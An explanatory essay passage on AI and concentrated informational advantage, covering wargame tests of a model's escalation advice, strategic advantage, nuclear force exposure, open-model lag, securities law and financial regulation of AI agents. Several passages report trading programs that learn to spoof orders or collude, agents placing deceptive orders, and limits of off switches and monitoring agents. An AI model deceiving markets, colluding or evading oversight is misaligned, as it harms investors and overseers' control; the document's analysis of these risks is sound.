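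Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without. Even so, the deadline result matters most for decision support. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have considered it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have been surprised by its advice just before a deadline.

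A more useful experiment would let human officers make the decision and show a model's advice to only half of them. If the advised officers escalated more often than the others, researchers would have measured the model's influence on the officers instead of how the model itself plays.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Influencing a government's decisions is far from dominating other countries. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one group to dominate the world. He argues that a leading AI project's chance of gaining one depends largely on how fast AI improves once it reaches roughly human ability. Competitors have time to copy the leader if the rise from there to superintelligence takes decades, but if it takes days, a project only a few months ahead might complete it before any other project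 begins.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters. If a system's capability doubles every *d* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Time for capability to double | Lead with a rival 4 months behind | Lead with a rival 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times |

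The rival is equally far behind in time in every row, but the gap in capability is much larger when progress is fast. Progress might become that fast if AI took over most of the work of improving AI. But the formula treats capability as a single quantity and leaves out what a more capable system can do with the information it has. A system that reasons 16 times as well still cannot read a message that nobody intercepted, and more analysis cannot remove the uncertainty from a chaotic process such as the weather.

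A technical lead brings dominance only if the leader can use it and accept the consequences. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but during that time it could not prevent the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. It had few bombs at first, and most Americans did not want another war.

### Could data expose nuclear forces?

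Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to dominance through information. A country that can destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked does not have to obey that enemy, however well informed it is. The strongest argument for such dominance is therefore that better analysis could find these weapons before their owner used them.

Most nuclear states protect their missiles by hiding them in submarines, moving them around on large vehicles, or putting them in hardened silos. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, computing and accuracy are making all three methods less safe. Data fusion, the combining of observations from many kinds of sensor, is central to their argument. One satellite image may show a truck under trees. With radar images, intercepted radio signals and records of where the truck has been, an analyst might conclude that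 it carries a missile.

The United States was already tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War, before modern AI. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviets learned much about the success of this tracking from spies in the American navy, and probably worried that their submarines on patrol would not survive.

An attacker would have to find almost everything. If it has a probability *p* of destroying each of N missile launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*^N. For a country with 200 launchers:

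| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would expect two launchers to survive, and each could destroy at least one city. But the attempts might not be independent. If the attacker had broken the code that every launcher used to report its position, it might find all 200 at once. An error in the shared analysis, however, might cause it to miss dozens.

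The defender can also deceive the system. Suppose 100,000 ordinary trucks look somewhat like launchers, and the attacker's system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both. It will flag 198 of the 200 launchers but also 1,000 trucks, so only about one flagged vehicle in six is a launcher. Decoys would make this worse, and a defender who knows which signs the system detects can produce them in the wrong place. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that AI may help states deceive each other as well as find each other's weapons.

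Movement also protects mobile launchers. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and by then a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres by road of where the attacker saw it. The attacker would need to keep tracking the launcher and redirect its weapons in flight, or attack from much closer.

If a frightened state could no longer hide its missiles, it could still threaten to launch them as soon as it detected an attack. It could also let military officers launch them if the political leaders were dead. The Board thought that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, might have been hinting at something like this in the early 1980s, when the country's leaders were old and ill. Such measures make it harder to disarm a country, but they also make accidental war more likely. A lead in data analysis, even one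 that the rival overestimates, could therefore make everyone less safe without letting the leading state dominate anyone.

### How quickly rivals get similar models

An information lead based on a better AI model may also be short-lived. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Using an index that combines results from many tests, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. To measure the gap on each day, its researchers took that day's best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model at the time had not been significantly better.

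The estimate rises to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model to score higher than the model it is catching. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models were not catching up.

The real gap is probably wider than the index shows. Developers may tune open models to do well on public tests, and these models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The index also omits some of the leading companies' best models, which they have not released. On cyber skills, which matter more to a military rival than the skills most school-like tests measure, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October,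 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

If AI improves at a steady pace, a lead of four to eight months is unlikely to bring lasting dominance, though it may be long enough to win a battle or a trade negotiation. A powerful rival state would also have its own closed models, which might be closer to the leader's than any open model is.

The models are only part of the lead, however. Downloading an excellent model does not give a country satellites, listening stations or years of labelled images, and it cannot acquire these in a few months. Ukraine has built its own decision-support systems during its war with Russia, including Delta, which combines battlefield data. But in March 2025 the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images. Ukraine kept its software and analysts but had to look elsewhere for some of the images.

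## Whether concentrated informational advantage needs new rules

The American government could cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images because it controlled the service that supplied them. If banks and ministries relied on a company's forecasts, the company would have similar power over them, without having to answer to voters. Whether this calls for new rules depends on what harm the company could do and how much of that harm existing law prevents.

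### Profits at other people's expense

In Kyle's model, everything the informed trader earns comes from people who know less. The wheat fund, for example, profits by buying today from farmers who could have sold for more a week later. If the same firm is better informed year after year, it keeps profiting at the expense of people who know less, and it can spend the money on data and computers that its rivals can't afford.

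The usual reply is that the fund's buying also spreads what it knows. When the fund pushes up the price, millers use wheat more sparingly and importers order more, even though they never see the forecast. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that nobody would pay for research without some profit from it, so a rule that removed that profit would also make prices less accurate. This reply is weaker when the fund learns something only slightly before everyone else. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that foreknowledge can be very valuable to its owner without benefiting society. Farmers can plant more wheat if they have six months' warning, but nobody can adjust production in one second, so a lead that short only affects which traders make the money.

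Each investor's loss would probably be small. In the earlier example of a system that made $23 billion a year, other traders lost a little under 2 cents for every $100 traded. Someone who traded a whole portfolio once a year would lose less to the system than most cheap index funds charge in fees.

Manipulation does more damage, but American and European law already prohibit it, and India's regulator had the power to act against Jane Street. American authorities usually have to show that somebody meant to deceive the market or was reckless. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that give a false signal or hold a price at an artificial level, whatever the trader intended. The difference will matter if a program learns by itself to place orders it will cancel, as Sarao did on purpose, because an American prosecutor might find nobody who intended to deceive. Competition law has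 a similar gap for programs that learn to collude. Lawmakers could narrow the first gap by holding firms responsible for what their programs learn to do, without limiting anyone's forecasts.

### Analysis that public bodies cannot check

A ministry that buys an answer from an AI company often can't inspect the data or the model behind it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which co-ordinates national financial authorities, described this problem for banks in draft advice published in June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB said that a supplier may change its model without adequate notice, and that customers may have no access to the training data. Public agencies that buy from the same companies have both problems.

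Central banks may soon depend more on such systems. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Breeden (2026) suggested that central banks could use agents to combine many kinds of data and imagine how a crisis might start. They might also build a "digital twin" of the financial system to simulate how its members would react to each other.

Credit ratings show how this kind of dependence can go wrong. Before 2008, American regulators had written the grades of a few private agencies into their rules, for instance to decide how much capital a firm needed. The agencies gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later failed, so rules that relied on those grades treated the bonds as safer than they were. In 2010 Congress ordered regulators to remove the ratings from their rules, though the agencies could still publish them.

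Holding AI to a standard that human advisers never met would be unfair. Officials have always relied on experts they couldn't fully check, and a forecast is easier to check than most advice because its outcome eventually becomes known. A ministry can keep a private list of questions and score the AI's answers. But this works badly for wars and financial crises, which are too rare to provide enough questions, and for policies the ministry never tries.

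A second supplier would help only if it made different mistakes. Under the earlier formula for averaging estimates, combining those of two equally good suppliers reduces the typical error by 29 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 per cent if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Comparing the suppliers' answers will not reveal a mistake they share.

Most of these remedies need no new law on AI companies. A government can use its own contracts to require notice of any change to the model, a right to test it, and a way to take its data elsewhere.

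### Early access to the strongest models

A developer has a new model before its customers do, and could use that head start to trade with the model or let one favoured fund do so. If the model could make $23 billion a year, a four-month head start would be worth about $7.7 billion. No model has performed anywhere near that well in public tests of AI trading, so this figure is hypothetical.

The clearest example of unequal access in 2026 concerned computer security. In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model but gave access only to selected organisations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Computer Weekly reports that Mythos had found decades-old vulnerabilities, and that major British banks began discussions with regulators that month. A bank with access could search its own systems for such flaws, while other banks had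 to wait or use a weaker model.

Equal access would have been fairer to the banks but more dangerous for their customers, because attackers would have received the model on the same day as defenders. Breeden adds that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then strike firms that have not yet installed it. Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to find flaws, write patches and install them.

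That time is short, since open models are, by Breeden's estimate, only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. The short lag limits the protection, but also the unfairness, because the excluded banks would soon have similar models.

In practice, the developer usually chooses who gets access first. It could reasonably choose the companies that maintain the most widely used software, or it could choose its best customers and claim that they are the most important. Regulators could reduce this problem without forcing an early release. For example, they could require the developer to publish its criteria, give supervisors access at the same time as private firms, and forbid participants to trade on what they found. The trading ban matters because a serious flaw in a company's main product can lower its share price.

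### Why a better analyst is not an insider

In the United States, trading on information others don't have is generally illegal only if someone has been deceived, because the main prohibition is a general rule against fraud. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1980 in the case of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer. Chiarella handled documents about planned takeovers that left the companies' names blank or used false ones. He worked out the real names and bought shares before the takeovers were announced. The Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares.

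Prosecutors later succeeded with a different argument against James O'Hagan, a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that one of his firm's clients was planning to take over. In 1997 the Supreme Court accepted that he had defrauded the firm and its client, because they had trusted him with the information and he had secretly used it for himself. Whether a trader may use an informational advantage therefore usually depends on where the information came from and whether using it broke a promise or some other duty.

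A fund that predicts a wheat shortage from satellite images it has paid for breaks no such duty, so the law treats its forecast differently from a stolen government report, even if the two are equally accurate. In another case, in 1983, the Supreme Court explained that banning all trading on unequal information could discourage analysts, whose work helps keep the market healthy.

European law has a different basis but treats analysis in much the same way. The Market Abuse Regulation prohibits anyone from dealing on inside information, even without a breach of trust. Inside information must be precise, unpublished and likely to have a significant effect on prices. According to the regulation's preamble, research and estimates based on public data do not count as inside information merely because they are valuable.

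Under the preamble, however, an unpublished forecast may itself be inside information if the market regularly expects it, or if its author is a recognised commentator whose views may move prices. A hedge fund that learned of a famous oracle's next announcement and traded on it could therefore break the law, even if the oracle had used only public data. The regulation also treats it as manipulation to take a position, publish an opinion that moves the price, and profit from the move without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. That covers much of the scheme in which a fund bets against a bank and then announces that the bank will probably fail.

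Some trades based on good research make people uncomfortable without obviously breaking these rules. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St Jude Medical and took its findings to Muddy Waters, a short-selling firm. Muddy Waters bet against St Jude's shares and published the claims, and the shares fell by about 5 per cent that day. Patients might have preferred MedSec to tell the manufacturer first, but the two firms were using MedSec's own research. A model that finds flaws cheaply could make such trades much more common.

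### When the supplier can read the questions

An AI company may learn a great deal from its customers' questions. A finance director might upload the plan for a takeover, or ask how to tell staff that a factory is closing. If an engineer at the AI company read this and bought shares, the case would look much like O'Hagan's.

The law has also dealt with people who traded on what they learned from many small records. Bonan Huang and Nan Huang, data analysts at the bank Capital One, searched its records of credit-card purchases to estimate retailers' sales, then traded before the retailers announced their results. Over about three years, they turned roughly $150,000 into more than $2.8 million. In 2016 a jury found them liable for fraud. The data belonged to their employer and they had no permission to use it this way, even though the analysis took skill and no single purchase revealed a company's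 results.

The case would have been harder if Capital One itself had done the trading. The SEC's 2021 case against App Annie is closer to that situation. App Annie collected confidential figures from companies that made mobile apps and sold investors estimates of the apps' performance. It had told the companies it would use their figures only in combined, anonymous form, but its staff used individual companies' figures to correct the estimates. App Annie paid about $10 million to settle.

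Suppose an AI company instead keeps its promise and studies its customers' questions only in aggregate. It counts how many of a retailer's suppliers are asking how to cope with smaller orders. If each supplier's question correctly indicates whether the retailer is doing well or badly 55 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 400 suppliers will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The AI company could then know how the retailer was doing before the retailer announced it, even though no single supplier revealed a secret.

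It is unclear whether trading on this would be illegal. Under the reasoning in O'Hagan's case, a person who openly tells the source of the information that he will trade on it has not deceived that source. Disclosing the trading in the AI company's terms of service might therefore be a defence in the United States, although a court could doubt that customers had read them. In Europe, lawyers could argue over whether 400 vague hints add up to precise information about the retailer.

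The problem is even harder if the company trains its next model on customers' conversations. The model may then forecast retailers better because of what suppliers typed, although no employee has read it. Courts do not seem to have decided whether a firm that trades with such a model is using confidential information.

Banks faced a similar conflict long before AI, because they advise companies on secret mergers while trading in the same companies' shares. American law requires brokers and investment advisers to have written procedures against the misuse of confidential information, and banks keep their merger advisers apart from their traders. AI developers are usually neither brokers nor investment advisers. A new rule could extend this duty to developers that serve many listed companies and ban them from trading on customers' questions, even in aggregate. The case for this rule is among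 the strongest of the possible new rules because it is narrow and addresses a definite harm.

### Which rules are already binding

Much of the discussion of AI in finance mixes rules that firms must follow with ideas that officials are still considering. Breeden said in June that existing frameworks, which apply to any technology, "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", but several of them still apply to agents.

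| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Reports of large holdings | Binding in the United States and the EU |
| Limit on index-option positions during the day in India | Binding since October 2025 |
| Trading halts after sharp price falls | Binding on American exchanges |
| A trading firm's own off switch | Binding in the EU |
| Market-wide off switch for AI trading | An idea that the Bank of England is exploring |
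| Direct oversight of critical suppliers | Binding in the EU and the UK, for suppliers that the authorities have named |
| Human approval for agents' riskier actions | Non-binding advice from the FSB |
| American rule on predictive data analytics | Withdrawn in June 2025 |

### Reporting large positions

American investment managers with at least $100 million in certain listed securities must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. These reports omit short sales and any shares that a firm bought and sold on the same day. Regulators privately receive better information, including daily reports of large futures positions.

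Such reports are most useful for detecting a build-up of identical positions. A supervisor who added up the holdings and debts of the twenty funds in the earlier example could see that a small fall in prices would force them all to sell.

Large positions can still escape notice. The investment firm Archegos built up large bets through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the return on a share to someone who does not own it. Several banks had such contracts with Archegos, but each saw only its own. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion. Even complete reports would list a fund's positions but not what would make it sell, or whether other funds use the same risk model.

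India has gone beyond reporting. Since October 2025 SEBI has limited a trader's net position in index options to ₹50 billion during the day, adjusted for how strongly each option responds to the index. The bet it attributes to Jane Street on 17 January 2024 was more than six times as large. The limit makes it harder to move an index and profit from a much larger bet on it, however good the trader's forecasts are. A trader could try to evade the limit by using several companies, so the regulator has to know who owns them.

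Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose something closer to continuous reporting. Regulators would run their own AI agents to collect anonymous data from many firms and look for signs of collusion or instability. Other programs would check each model inside the firm, apply the firm's own rules, and carry out independent audits. The paper's example is a group of trading agents that start placing deceptive orders.

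Agents run by the regulator might detect a dangerous pattern that no single firm could see. But they could also miss the same things as the models they monitor, and their data would attract thieves. Kurshan and colleagues recommend using varied and decentralised components, partly because an attacker who took over a few components would not control the whole system. This is an academic design, and no regulator is required to adopt it.

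### Trading halts and off switches

Except late in the day, American exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. If it falls 20 per cent, they close until the next day. Trading stopped four times under these rules in March 2020, each time at 7 per cent. After the crash of May 2010, regulators also limited how far an individual share can move within a few minutes.

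A trading halt prevents programs from reacting to each other and gives slower buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause did in 2010. But people who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced a system that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The market fell 7 per cent on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the system. Investors had other worries that week, so the halts may have been only part of the cause of the falls.

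Trading halts tied to a stock index are also not triggered by problems that barely move the index. A rule based on the S&P 500 would not have stopped trading when quantitative funds lost money in August 2007.

An off switch is more selective than a market-wide halt because it stops only certain programs. EU rules already require firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Such a switch would have helped Knight Capital if someone had understood the problem and used it. The FSB's draft also describes gentler versions, in which people gradually take over from the program.

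Breeden also said in her speech that the Bank of England's joint research on herding could explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not announce a design, a date or a new legal power.

An authority with a market-wide switch would first have to know which orders came from AI. An exchange may know that a program placed an order, but not whether the program had learned its strategy or whether a person had merely asked an AI for advice. The authority would also have to decide very quickly whether the AI was causing a fall in prices or responding correctly to bad news. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists detection, distributed systems and people's dependence on them among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, and all of these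 would be problems in a market.

The switch could make a crash worse. In the earlier example, twenty funds with borrowed money turned a 1 per cent fall into one of 1.9 per cent. If the switch also removed enough market makers that each sale moved the price twice as far, the same formula would give a total fall of 25 per cent. Other investors would probably buy before that happened, but the authority would still have shut down some of the buyers in the middle of a crash. Stopping all trading, or switching off one faulty program, would be safer than switching off everything that uses AI.

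Breeden also raised the possibility of building public-policy aims into the goals of trading agents, such as having an agent keep buying when prices fall sharply. But the agent's owner would bear the losses, while a rival whose agent stopped buying would benefit from the calmer market. EU rules already require some algorithmic market makers to agree to quote prices for at least half of each trading day. The duty does not apply in exceptional conditions, including extreme volatility across the market, when other traders most need those quotes.

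### Overseeing the suppliers

Supplier oversight is meant to cover companies that many financial firms depend on at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, allows European authorities to oversee critical technology suppliers directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Bloomberg, and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business, but no company known mainly for developing language models.

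The authorities can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier that refuses to co-operate with their inquiries. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using that supplier. That threat is hard to carry out, because forcing many banks to leave a supplier they can't replace could cause the disruption the law aims to prevent.

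British law gives the Treasury a similar power to name critical suppliers. The regulators' rules for those suppliers took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had named none. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this in its January 2026 report, which also accused the regulators of waiting to see what would happen. The committee wanted the main AI and cloud suppliers named by the end of 2026. It also asked for AI-specific stress tests, and for clearer guidance on consumer protection and on which managers are responsible when AI causes harm.

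The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI-related incident, Computer Weekly reports. Breeden rejected the accusation of waiting, but in April the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority agreed to take steps. The two regulators could not resolve the complaint about suppliers, because only the Treasury can name those suppliers. The committee can press ministers and regulators to act but cannot order them to.

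Both laws are mainly about keeping services running and data secure, so they are much better suited to an outage than to a mistake shared by many customers. A model could always be available, pass every security inspection, and still give all its customers the same wrong estimate of risk.

The FSB advises firms to list the AI suppliers they depend on and plan how they would leave them, for example by switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand. But these plans can fail together. If twenty banks name the same alternative, that company will receive twenty urgent requests on the day their shared supplier breaks down. Supervisors could find such overlaps by collecting the lists and comparing them. They could also ask which model each firm's trading program uses, which would help reveal shared dependence that position reports and inspections of individual firms cannot show. This would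 take little effort, since a well-run firm should already have the information.

Breeden suggests preparing for failure as well as trying to prevent it. She asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. She gives Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as an example. Backups would protect customers whichever supplier failed, but a second system would help little if it ran on the same faulty model.

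### What agents may do alone

The FSB's June draft set out 12 practices for using AI, from the responsibilities of company boards to the management of suppliers. The FSB describes them as a menu rather than an international standard, and it cannot impose them. Even so, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expects them to influence how national supervisors treat banks.

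Several suggestions for agents would require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value and would deny agents direct access to payment systems. Each agent could also have its own identifier, only the permissions it needs, and a record of its transactions. These controls target mistaken or unauthorised actions. A person is most likely to catch a mistake if it is large and unusual and there is time to examine it.

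A limit on the size of each transaction is easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that needs approval above €1 million can send €2 million without it, in twenty payments of €100,000. A limit on the daily total would stop this. Trading is harder to control, because dividing a large order into small ones is normal and saves money. Fast trading also leaves no time for approval, and Breeden thinks it unlikely that a person could be involved in every action an agent takes.

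Reviewers may also approve everything they see. The FSB recommends looking for staff who never change an agent's recommendations, and judging reviewers by the quality of their decisions. That is good advice, although a reviewer who always agrees with an excellent agent may be right. To tell the difference, a firm could occasionally insert a recommendation it knows to be wrong and check whether reviewers catch it.

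Even careful reviewers would do little to prevent herding. In the earlier example of twenty funds with borrowed money, a reviewer at any one fund would have good reason to approve its forced sale, and could not see that the other nineteen were selling too.

Testing inside a firm may not protect the rest of the market. The FSB describes a large bank that tried to replace an ordinary trading model with one based on machine learning. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently perform better and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed it. The tests protected the bank well, but a model that was good for the bank and bad for the rest of the market might have passed them.

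The financial industry asked the FSB to keep its advice general. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive rules, and welcomed the FSB's acknowledgement that avoiding AI also has risks (GFMA, 2026). General principles suit a technology that changes quickly, but they let firms decide how strict to be, and a firm has little reason to pay to protect its competitors.

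The FSB published the final version of its advice on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened the advice on agents because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest and the particular risks involved. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and to oversee riskier uses more closely. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), oversight should also depend on how independent, complex and explainable the system is.

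The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now says that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The change is an improvement because a company can give an employee more responsibility after a year of good work, but an agent's good record may mean little after its supplier has changed the model.

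Many firms are still deciding how to use agents, so the advice may reach them in time. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of respondents from the financial sector said they were actively adopting agents, including the 29 per cent of all respondents who were only running trials, according to TechCentral (2026).

### The American proposal that the SEC withdrew

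In July 2023 the SEC proposed binding rules on a different danger, that brokers and investment advisers would use technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour in ways that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. Firms would have had to look for such conflicts and remove them or neutralise their effect. For example, if a trading app selected messages that made customers trade more often, and those trades earned money for the broker but lost money for the customers, the broker would have had to change the app.

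The proposal was aimed at companies that use what they know about customers to influence them. That power is closer to an AI adviser's than to that of a hedge fund with a better forecast. The proposal would not have stopped a fund from trading on its own analysis, and would have done little about many firms selling at once.

Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, which was a good reason to narrow the rule. They also objected that brokers and advisers already had duties towards their customers. This is partly persuasive, since American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. However, an app can use its design and timing to encourage people to trade without clearly recommending anything.

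The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it would have to publish a new one to return to the subject. Brokers' and advisers' existing duties still apply, but the proposed duty to check their predictive technology for conflicts of interest never took effect.
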